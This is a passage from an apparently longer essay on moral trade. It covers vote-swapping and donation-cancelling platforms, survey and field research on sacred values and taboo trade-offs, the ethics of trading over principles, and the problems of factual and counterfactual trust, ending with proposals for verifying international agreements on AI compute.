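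Repledge asked the FEC in March 2012 whether this was legal. The commissioners split three to three, but an answer required four votes, and the site came down before anyone could trade. In 2015, Ord presumed that it came down because of unresolved legal questions. The FEC approved the plan for the next presidential election in November 2015, but Repledge still never opened.

The founders told Eric Neyman, a graduate student who hoped to build a similar platform, that the main obstacle was legal. They expected the political parties to sue over the lost donations, and they thought the FEC's ruling was open to interpretation (Neyman 2020, *Getting money out of politics and into charity*). The other obstacle they have mentioned is cost, and Zolt estimated that such a platform would cost about $250,000 to create. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc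 instead writes that Repledge lacked funds, and that its founder put the cost of running it in 2012 at $2 million, mostly to set up a payment system.

Both obstacles could be real, since lawsuits are expensive. Repledge expected to charge a fee of about 1 percent, so it would have needed $25 million in pledges to cover the lower estimate of its legal costs and $200 million to cover the higher one.

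Neyman's platform, Pact, also struggled. In *Status update*, Neyman (2021) describes emailing about 2,000 campaign donors. Five answered a survey, all of them Democrats, and three were interested in using the platform. For this kind of outreach to be worthwhile, about one recipient in 400, or five people, had to want to use Pact and be notified when it was ready to take donations, but only one did. Unsolicited emails are a poor test of demand, and only about 12 percent of recipients opened them. But campaign consultants also warned Neyman that donors would worry about Pact stealing their money, and the team could not find a Republican to join it.

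Candidates have had more success dealing with each other directly. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed to the People's Pledge. Truthout's *Public Citizen and Common Cause Call on Candidates to Reject Outside Spending* explains that if an outside group paid for an advertisement, the candidate who benefited had to give half its cost to a charity the opponent chose. For example, a $200,000 advertisement that helped Brown would have cost his campaign $100,000. Each candidate therefore had a reason to ask friendly groups to stay out of the race. Advertisements are also much easier to check than secret votes.

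The pledge resembles arms control more than moral trade, because two candidates with identical moral views could also gain from it. The American Prospect (2026) reports that a group of donors and activists has urged Democratic primary candidates to take the pledge. It also describes a new organisation, American Priorities, that promised to offset spending by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and put more than $1 million behind one candidate. Repledge hoped to redirect money from this kind of spending race to charity.

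### Why markets for moral trade are rare

Most people surveyed say they would accept a trade of this kind. In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone who planned to give $100 to the opposite side. When the donations were for Democratic and Republican causes, 86 percent said they would agree that both give to a charity they liked instead. For donations to pro-choice and pro-life groups, 73 percent agreed. Days before that year's presidential election, Pelc put a similar deal to 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, with the money going to public parks, and 83 percent accepted.

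These choices were hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by making them. The people most likely to donate may also be harder to persuade. In the second survey, 78 percent of strong partisans accepted the deal, compared with 88 percent of moderates.

The first survey also asked people for their main reason to hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| The other person might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
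| Organisations on my side are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

These answers help test several of Tomasik's explanations for why opponents don't cancel their donations. One is that each side is overconfident about how much its money achieves. Another is that one side is more effective, but the other won't admit this by accepting unequal terms. Roughly one person in eight gave their own side's effectiveness as their main concern, which gives these explanations some support, but about twice as many were worried about being cheated. A market could also allow for unequal effectiveness. Ord suggests letting a donor offer, for example, to cancel each dollar against 80 cents from the other side. Neyman considered unequal trades but thought they would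 make the platform too complicated.

Tomasik also points out that campaigns may have side benefits. Planned Parenthood provides many services besides political lobbying, so a donation to a pro-life group doesn't simply cancel a donation to Planned Parenthood. This could deter donors to some charities from trading. It explains the failure of Repledge and Pact less well, because they dealt only with money for election candidates.

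Some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on, and cancelling their donations would defeat much of that purpose. Pelc's surveys can't test this because hypothetical donations don't affect a donor's reputation. Other donors want influence over whoever wins. A participant in the online discussion *USD5 billion in moral trade surplus* notes that three of Gore's top five donors were also among Bush's top five. Donors who give to both candidates have little reason to join a scheme for people who want one of them to lose.

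The law clearly stopped the vote swaps of 2000 and delayed Repledge, but it can't explain why similar markets are missing outside elections. Ord knew of nothing that would prevent a website from cancelling donations to gun rights charities against donations to gun control charities, and Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that cancelled opposed donations.

A platform can also attract people who never intended to give to a party. Suppose Maya, who would never give to a political party, plans to give $100 to charity. She could pledge it to the Democrats and have it matched with $100 from a Republican. Her $100 still goes to charity, the Republican's $100 joins it, and only the Republican candidate loses money. Neyman suggested sending half of all matched money to the candidates anyway, so that Maya would gain nothing by pretending, but this would also halve the benefit to charity. This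 is a problem of counterfactual trust, because the Republican needs to know what Maya would have done without the deal.

The evidence suggests that the main obstacles to these trades are distrust and the cost of setting up a market. Charitable funders who already know each other could avoid much of both. For example, the animal welfare and global health teams of one foundation could share the cost of a campaign for slower-growing chickens, which would suffer less and might need fewer antibiotics. Reducing antibiotic use would serve the global health team's goals because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria.

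Telling people that politicians already make such deals may not make them more willing to trade. Before answering the first survey, half the participants read a short description of logrolling in Congress. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing, possibly because it reminded them of their objections to bargaining over principles.

### Trades between governments

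Moral trade looks less rare if one counts deals involving governments. Pelc describes how the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, in return for Bolivia creating protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar deals have followed. Norway and other wealthy countries also contribute to the Amazon Fund, which supports efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil. These are mostly mixed moral trades, in which one side wants to protect nature and the other wants money for development, though the 
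second side may also value the forest.

Pelc argues that many modern trade agreements also contain moral trades. A rich country opens its market, and in exchange a poorer one accepts stricter rules on labour, human rights or the environment. Critics suspect that such rules are meant to protect the rich country's industries from competition. The same agreement could have both moral and protectionist motives, so it is hard to say how much of this trade is moral.

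AI-empowered groups would share some of the advantages of governments. A few wealthy groups could easily find one another and pay for negotiators, so the costs that made Repledge fail would hardly matter. They could also deal with each other repeatedly, as legislators do. But if they bargained only in pairs, they could end up like Dana, Eli and Farah, with each deal harming whoever was left out.

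AI-empowered groups might also lack protections that the smaller traders had. Repledge planned to have a payment company hold the donors' money, and the owners of the vote-swapping sites could take a state official to court. It is unclear whether trading would make AI-empowered groups less hostile to one another. In the second survey, Pelc asked half the participants about their tolerance for the other party before the proposed trade, and the other half after telling them that their opponent had agreed to it. Tolerance was slightly higher in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the abstract of another version of the study, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may reduce polarization.

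Trades between groups could also have higher stakes. A group that gives up weapons or computing power in a bad trade may be too weak to refuse the next demand, whereas a vote swapper whose partner cheats has wasted only one vote, and a legislator who makes a bad trade can still vote on the next bill.

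## Will people trade over what they hold sacred?

The Americans in Pelc's first survey were less willing to trade donations over abortion than over party politics, even though only an imaginary $100 was at stake. AI-empowered groups might have to bargain over a holy city, or over the treatment of beings that one side considers persons and the other considers property. People may refuse to trade such things at any price, and naming a price can make them angrier.

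### Taboo trade-offs

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to exchange for money or other ordinary goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) adds that a community treats such a value as infinitely important, so even comparing it with something ordinary causes offence. Sacred values need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and individual freedom.

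A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary. If a mother worked out how much money she would accept for her child, her friends would think less of her, even if she settled on a sum nobody could pay. Part of being a parent is refusing to do that calculation, and Tetlock and colleagues think the same is true of friendship and loyalty to a country.

Between 1991 and 1994, these psychologists recruited 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and taboo ones, such as votes, transplant organs and the right to adopt a child. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 4.48 for taboo purchases and 2.68 for routine ones. The libertarians, only 12 of them, hardly minded either kind. The researchers also asked everyone to help a campaign against auctioning adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives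 were more willing to help if they had already read the list of taboo purchases. The psychologists call this moral cleansing, a desire to reaffirm one's values after merely thinking about a forbidden trade.

In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another dying boy. This is a tragic trade-off, because both options are sacred. Some people read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. The table gives their average outrage at him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

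| What Robert chose | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over $1 million for the hospital | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| $1 million for the hospital over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over another child | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Another child over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought worse of Robert when he hesitated over the money, even if he then saved Johnny. They thought better of him when he hesitated over which of two children to save. A leader who spends weeks studying a cash offer for sacred land could therefore lose her followers' trust even if she turns it down. That gives leaders a reason to reject such offers at once or consider them in secret.

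In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. Robert, for example, could say that the $1 million would buy equipment that saves other children. Some researchers concluded that such sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred", and that people will compromise on them if offered enough. But much of the evidence came from North American students with nothing at stake.

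### Offering money for peace

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran survey experiments with people who had a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all living in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

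All the participants opposed the compromises the researchers described. Some were also moral absolutists, who would reject a compromise however much it benefited their people. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

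Everyone then read about a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states and require a painful concession from their own side. A random third read only this deal, another third read it with an added material benefit, and the rest read it with an added symbolic concession from the other side. The researchers tested two deals in each population.

| Who read it | What their side would concede | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
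|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
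| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
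| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

The material benefit reduced opposition among people who disliked the concession but did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect. But absolutists who read the deal with the benefit felt more anger and disgust than absolutists who read the basic deal, and they expected that more of their own people would support violent opposition. This happened even when the benefit was a life without war or terrorism.

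Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack fell by about half.

These concessions had little practical value. For example, the basic deal shown to settlers already kept Palestinian refugees out of Israel, so by renouncing the right of return, Palestinians would give up a claim but no homes. The concessions also didn't make people more confident that the deal would bring peace. People seem to have responded to the other side's sacrifice itself. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the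 right of return.

But the deals were hypothetical, and a person can be less angry about a deal and still reject it. The evidence about violence is also weaker than the evidence about anger. Among settlers, the average fall in expected support for violence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the study reports no such fall among students.

### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

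Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, list later experiments in which material offers backfired, in disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia, Kashmir and the Babri mosque in India, and nuclear energy in Iran. At least one researcher from the 2007 study worked on each of these, so a replication by an unconnected team would add a lot to the evidence. Sheikh and colleagues also note that offers of money for the right of return had angered even Palestinians who did not call it sacred. Asking people whether a value is sacred may therefore miss some people who will react as if it were.

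Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked 1,418 of them to consider a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some read only about this deal, while others also read that the United Nations would give Iran $40 billion, or that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. About 14 percent held nuclear energy sacred. The money and the threat had similar effects on this group, so the researchers analysed the two together and found that they lowered approval and raised expected anger. Neither made a measurable difference to everyone else, so on average the $40 billion did not increase support for the deal.

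The other 579 people considered the same deal for nuclear weapons. About 13 percent of them, or 75 people, held these weapons sacred, and the money and sanctions did not backfire among them. With so few people, the study could easily have missed an effect, and its direct comparison of weapons with energy was inconclusive. Participants were mostly male graduates, and more than two-fifths lived outside Iran.

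Nuclear energy became sacred much more recently than Jerusalem did. To explain this, Dehghani and colleagues point to the Iranian government's rhetoric, including a minister's comparison of the sanctions to those that the Prophet Muhammad and his followers endured. Hostile treatment may also make values sacred. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran 2025) describes research in which people who felt socially excluded came to treat values as sacred that had previously been only important to them. An AI-empowered group might deliberately encourage its members to hold something sacred, since a rival who believes the group will never trade it may stop asking for it.

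Atran rejects the idea that these values are only pseudo-sacred, because people in real conflicts die for them. Shortly before Israel removed its settlers from Gaza, his team asked the settlers about a compensation package the government was actually offering, and they fiercely rejected it. But he grants that few conflicts involve such extreme sacrifice. His theory is mainly about fighters and their committed supporters, and doesn't model the strategic decisions of the leaders who would sign a treaty.

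Even committed supporters can change how far they will go. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes a small group of people who supported an associate of Al Qaeda and learned that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for certain values. The supporters were outraged, especially when the value was sacred, but they also became less willing themselves, and the study found no sign that sacred values were an exception. Sheikh and colleagues, however, found that Palestinians who held a value sacred were less easily swayed by what others thought of it. People might therefore keep a sacred value but become less ready to kill for it, which may be enough for peace.

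### Would a principled person make the trade?

People's anger helps predict which deals they will refuse, but it doesn't show whether they are right to. Ord argues that, of the main schools of ethics, consequentialism has the least difficulty with moral trade. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and most of them do not mind who brings about a good result. They may also be the least reliable partners, because most forms of consequentialism would require them to break a deal if nobody could enforce it and cheating would not damage their reputation.

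A person who believes in strict duties cannot offer to do something that her duties forbid. A pacifist group, for example, could not offer soldiers in exchange for an alliance, though it could offer money or land. A person with strict duties may also see less point in changing other people's behaviour. A vegetarian who thinks it is wrong to eat meat may care much more about avoiding it herself than about whether others do. But if her reason is that animals suffer, Ord argues, she should see at least some value in persuading others to stop.

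She might still object that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth, because he does it only for the deal. Ord answers that Victoria's persuading him may have moral worth even if his vegetarianism does not. He adds that society already gives people selfish reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison.

These replies deal with good acts done for the wrong reasons, but not with helping someone else to do wrong. Ord suggests that a person whose duties forbid her to lie might still be free to persuade someone else to lie, but many people who believe in duties would call her complicit. The problem would be worse for a group that gave up computing power knowing that its partner would use it for something the group considers an atrocity. But strict duties also make some trades easier. If a group believes that it must never lie or break a promise, others can rely on the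 deals it does accept.

Virtue ethicists care about character, and may object that Paul does not become compassionate just because Victoria donates to charity. Ord replies with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what is just, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. A few years without meat might make Paul care more about animals. But the donations might instead teach him that animals matter only when somebody pays, and Ord offers no evidence either way.

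In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason for refusing. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and make faster progress. A utilitarian would therefore tell George to accept. Williams objected that George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, so expecting him to set it aside whenever doing so would produce better results is an attack on his integrity.

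Moral trade can put people in George's position. Suppose a group that abhors autonomous weapons could prevent a great deal of suffering by building some for a rival that would close its factory farms in return. Refusing would allow suffering that the group itself considers terrible. Under Ord's account, the group need not accept, and it could offer something other than weapons, as Victoria does when she gives money and remains a vegetarian. Williams, for his part, did not think that people should always refuse. In his other famous example, soldiers will kill all twenty prisoners unless Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought that Jim probably should.

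### Rotten compromises

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people should often accept an unjust compromise for the sake of peace, but must refuse some compromises whatever the consequences. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. One of his examples is the bargain over slavery in the US Constitution. Delegates from the northern and southern states preferred it to having no union, so it was a Pareto improvement by their own values, but the enslaved people had no say in it.

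Margalit's rule is hardest to accept when refusing a deal would lead to a war that killed the regime's victims along with everyone else. A war between AI-empowered groups might do that. But if groups were willing to accept any deal to avoid war, the most reckless group could get whatever it wanted by threatening one.

The groups might also disagree about which deals are rotten. Margalit's definition concerns cruelty to human beings, but a group that believes digital minds can suffer might also find a deal rotten if it allows cruelty to them. Its partner might regard the same deal as an agreement about software. While both groups are still reflecting on their values, neither can be sure it is right about which beings matter morally.

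### Which deals are left?

The experiments suggest that groups should each give up a sacred claim rather than offer money for something sacred. That turns a taboo trade-off into something closer to a tragic one. It may not be enough, because Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the basic Iranian deal less than other Iranians did, even though it required Israel to give up its own nuclear programme. Money might be more acceptable after a symbolic concession, as Hamad's remark about an apology suggests. Ord proposes a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services, which might ease their anxiety about mixing the sacred with the ordinary.

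Symbolic concessions depend on finding words that both sides can accept, and AI mediators might help with that. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had an AI system draft statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about social and political questions. Participants criticised the drafts, and the system revised them. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

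The results were different when AI helped people argue about gun control, the subject that divides Rebecca and Christopher. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages. The assistant improved the conversations but did not change people's views on policy. Both experiments used models much weaker than today's. Neither required anyone to give something up, so they don't show whether a mediator could get people to accept a concession they consider taboo.

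Mutual restraint may be easier to agree on, because neither side has to renounce its beliefs. For example, two groups that claim the same holy site could both promise not to build there, and each could go on teaching that the site belongs to it. People with strict duties can usually accept such a deal too, unless they believe they have a duty to act, such as to rescue people the other side is mistreating.

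Groups could also live apart, in separate territories or under separate institutions. This suits groups whose sacred values are mainly about how their own members should live. Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, could build their temples in different galaxies. But many of the settlers would not trade the land they held sacred for anything, and a distant galaxy could not replace Jerusalem. Separation also cannot satisfy a group that believes nobody anywhere should be tortured or enslaved.

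For that group, an agreement to leave each other alone could be a rotten compromise, because it would abandon whoever lived under the other side's rule. A guaranteed right to leave would give those people some protection, if somewhere else would take them in. Animals could not use this right, nor could digital minds whose owners controlled the computers they ran on.

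## How can each side check what the other does and would have done?

If two groups promise not to build on a holy site, each can check by looking at the site. A promise not to run computer programs that contain suffering is much harder to check. The other group can't see the programs run, the promise has no end date, and the group that made it may never have wanted to run such programs.

Ord considers a lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. He distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is keeping the deal, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that it would not have done the same without the deal.

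### Is the other side keeping its promise?

Even buying apples from a neighbour takes some factual trust, since the banknote could be forged and the apples could rot sooner than the seller said. But the buyer can see the apples, and the exchange takes only a minute. When Paul gives up meat for Victoria, the deal lasts for years and she doesn't see most of his meals.

One remedy is to check from time to time. Ord suggests that a donor could show receipts at the end of the tax year, and the other side could call off the deal if there were none. This works for Victoria's donations, but Paul cannot use receipts to show that he has not eaten meat. Many of the promises that would keep the peace between groups are also promises to refrain from something, which are often harder to check than promises to act because keeping them leaves no record.

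Checking helps because the deal repeats, so a cheat who is caught loses all the later rounds. In a single exchange between people who cannot watch each other, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in a repeated deal, keeping the deal is worth 3 points a year to each side, cheating an honest partner is worth 5, and having no deal is worth 0. If each side checks once a year and walks away from a cheat, each does better by staying honest as long as the deal has at least a 40 percent chance of continuing from each year to the next. If they check only every second year, a cheat can collect 5 points twice, so the chance has to be at least 63 percent. It also helps if neither side knows which round will be the last, because both would have reason to cheat in that one.

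Penalties can make up for weak inspection. A court would not force Paul to keep to a diet, just as it would not force an actor to make a film, but it could make him pay for breaking his word. Ord proposes escrow, in which each side deposits money with a third party and loses it if it breaks the deal. If secretly eating meat is worth $500 a year to Paul and Victoria has a one-in-20 chance of finding out, a deposit of more than $10,000 makes his expected loss from cheating greater than his gain. Deposits also cost honest people money. If one in 100 is wrongly found guilty each year, a $10,000 deposit costs an honest Paul $100 a year on average.

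AI-empowered groups would have trouble finding anyone to hold the deposit. The holder would have to be strong enough to keep it from both sides and neutral enough to judge disputes between them. Each group could instead leave something valuable on the other's territory, but then each would be tempted to falsely accuse the other of a violation and keep what it was holding. A group that gains enough by breaking a deal may also break it openly, and better checking can't prevent that.

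### Would they have done it anyway?

Victoria also needs to know that Paul would not have become a vegetarian without the trade. Shoppers seldom face this problem, because greengrocers wouldn't give them vegetables for free. Friends face it more often, because they already want to help each other. Ord thinks this may be one reason trade between friends is hard to set up.

A contract doesn't solve this problem, because a court could, with effort, find out what Paul ate last year, but not what he would have eaten without the deal. Paul may not know either. He might be sure that he wouldn't have given up meat this year but have no idea whether he would have five years from now.

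The problem grows with the length of the deal. If Paul had a 10 percent chance each year of giving up meat for good without a deal, Victoria's money would have a 90 percent chance of making a difference in the first year but only a 35 percent chance in the tenth. She would pay for ten years of vegetarianism and could expect to cause fewer than six.

The deal can also change what Paul would do without it. If a few years without meat lead him to care about animals, Victoria will be paying for something he would now do anyway, and he will have a reason not to tell her. Groups still working out their values are especially likely to change in this way. A group that accepts money to close its factory farms might have closed them a decade later after more thought. A partner who suspects this may wait, and the animals will suffer in the meantime.

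Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest to achieve when a deal lasts no more than about a year and the parties are friends, or people of known moral character who can believe each other's honest guesses about what they would have done without the deal. Hostile groups don't have this kind of relationship. Unlike friends, they don't expect free favours from each other, which is an advantage, but they have more reason to fear that the other side took up a practice only to get something in return for stopping.

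### Getting paid to stop

*Counterfactual Trust* (Jeff Kaufman, 2014) gives the example of a seaside house whose owner is considering adding a second storey, which would block a neighbour's view. Suppose the view is worth $50,000 to the neighbour and the extra storey $20,000 to the owner. If the neighbour pays the owner $35,000 not to build, both are better off. But an owner who never wanted a second storey can ask for the same $35,000, without an open threat, just by applying for planning permission. Kaufman suspects that people condemn such deals as extortion because the neighbour can't tell these two owners apart, even though some of the deals would benefit both sides.

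The same thing could happen in a market for vegetarianism. Kaufman worries that if many people were buying and selling promises not to eat meat, some would eat it only so that they could sell the promise. Sellers who pretended to like meat would waste the buyers' money. Sellers who really started eating it would also harm animals, so the market could increase the suffering that its customers were paying to reduce. A group could similarly build factory farms it had no use for, and the more its rivals hated them, the more it could charge to close them. Buyers can also pretend to object to something harmless so that the other side pays them to tolerate it.

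One defence is to pay only for ending practices that began before anyone offered money. This removes the reason to start new ones after the offer, but it rewards whoever was behaving worst on the chosen date, and a group that closed its farms a year earlier gets nothing. Groups that expect the offer can also start practices before it is made so that they qualify for payment.

Kaufman is more hopeful about charities, which face a milder form of the problem. A charity that says it can save a life for a certain sum is making a claim about what would happen without the donation, and it has an incentive to name a low figure. Another donor might also have given the money if the first had not. He proposes good independent evaluation of both how well a charity's programmes work and how much more money it could use.

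He adds that Rebecca and Christopher's $2,000 brings Oxfam slightly closer to the point where it can't use more money, and donors who notice this may give elsewhere. If those donors share Rebecca and Christopher's values, little is lost. But people with widely differing views support a compromise charity such as Oxfam, and some of them might spend the money they would have given to Oxfam on a gun campaign.

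Charitable funders could check what each other would have done in several other ways. A funder's past donations are good evidence of what it would have done next, and they are hard to fake, because it would have to spend years supporting projects it thought were second best. It could also publish its method for comparing projects and stick to it, so that others could work out its likely choices. An outside evaluator could estimate what the funder would do without a deal. Evaluators of carbon offsets in California make a similar estimate when they project what emissions would have been without a project and subtract the emissions they measure. Prediction markets could also estimate what a funder would do without a deal, but bets on this can be settled only if there is no deal.

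These methods suit funders with long records and similar ways of weighing evidence better than they suit armed groups. Armed groups keep their plans secret, and their past conduct is a poor guide to what they would do when a new technology gives them choices that nobody has faced before. An outside evaluator would also be working for clients with far more at stake than buyers and sellers of carbon credits have.

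### When each side hides how much it cares

Even honest funders have a reason to understate how much they like a joint project. Suppose the campaign for slower-growing chickens costs $1 million. The global health team thinks a dollar spent on it does 40 percent as much good as a dollar spent on its best alternative, so it would pay up to $400,000. The animal welfare team's figure is 70 percent, so it would pay up to $700,000. Together they can afford the campaign. But if each team understates its figure by 10 percentage points to pay a smaller share, their offers add up to only $900,000 and the campaign fails. The temptation is strong because a low figure also makes it easier to believe that a team would not have paid for the campaign alone.

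In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only how much a deal matters to themselves, no bargaining procedure will get them to make every deal that would benefit both. The result applies when either can walk away, no outsider adds money, and neither can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists.

The following example shows how deals get lost. One group would pay another to stop running programs that contain suffering. The value of stopping to the buyer and its cost to the seller are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $120 million. Each side secretly writes down a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's demand, they trade at the price halfway between. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of what stopping is worth to it plus $10 million, and the seller demands two-thirds of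 its cost plus $30 million.

| Worth to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Buyer's bid | Seller's demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $30 million | $70 million | $50 million | Deal at $60 million |
| $90 million | $45 million | $70 million | $60 million | Deal at $65 million |
| $90 million | $75 million | $70 million | $80 million | No deal |

In the last row, any price between $75 million and $90 million would have left both better off. But the buyer bid low and the seller asked for more than its cost, each hoping for a better price. With these strategies, they reach a deal only when stopping is worth at least $30 million more than it costs. They miss about 44 percent of the deals that would have helped both, but lose only about 16 percent of the total gain because most of the missed deals would have brought small gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure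 would do better on average in this example.

The theorem is less discouraging when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If stopping never cost one group more than $40 million and was always worth at least $50 million to the other, they could fix the price at $45 million and trade every time. So groups should often still be able to trade concessions that clearly matter little to one side and a lot to the other, although they may haggle over the price. Deals are most at risk when both sides care a great deal and neither knows who cares more. Disputes over land are often like this, and if the groups are armed, a missed deal could lead to war.

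### What AI could help to check

Arms inspectors have often had something physical to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts developed equipment that told the two apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the missile bases. According to the same paper, nobody has a comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens.

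Political promises about AI can also be too vague to check. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that neither side has explained how this will work. An officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds might satisfy the wording, and a foreign inspector would struggle to show that the officer was not really making the decisions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of AI risks.

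Researchers have mostly started with things they can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a treaty would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so it examines limits on the amount of computing used to train a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that showing a model stayed under such a limit does not show that the limit served its purpose. A moral trade about suffering in computer programs would face the same difficulty, because the groups could count programs long before they agreed on which ones suffer.

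Baker and colleagues say an inspector has to check four things: that the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no secret data centres. A cheat will target whichever check is weakest. They describe six ways to do the checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

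Groups will probably be able to evade technical methods until researchers have improved them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. That is a serious weakness if AI does most of the work, since a data centre with few human staff has few potential whistleblowers. All six methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, whereas a group that promised never to torture a digital mind could break its promise on a much smaller scale.

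Inspection is easier to accept if it doesn't expose secrets. One approach is confidential computing, in which a chip hides code and data even from the machine's owner and can certify what software it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the versions built into AI chips do not yet work across several chips, whereas training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would compute a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator would store the data. Later, the inspector could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a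 secure facility. The facility would check the data against the work the operator had declared, without showing it to the inspector.

Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Splitters in the optical cables would let the operator see everything sent to the inspector and confirm that it was only hashes. The device would also scramble the timing of messages and rewrite unused parts of their labels, because the operator could otherwise hide information in either.

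A few thousand random checks can catch widespread cheating. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. But if only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3 percent chance. The method therefore suits a promise to keep something rare better than a promise never to do it. Cankaya and colleagues also leave the problem of hidden data centres to others. Their device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of a monitored data centre, but it would not stop the work itself. The device is still a design, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

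Publishing such designs could help people evade verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how to check limits on research itself, acknowledges this risk.

### Proofs and tests

Mathematical proof offers stronger assurance for some software. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. For the same reason, a group could accept a proof written by its enemy's AI, as long as it ran the checker itself and agreed with the statement being proved.

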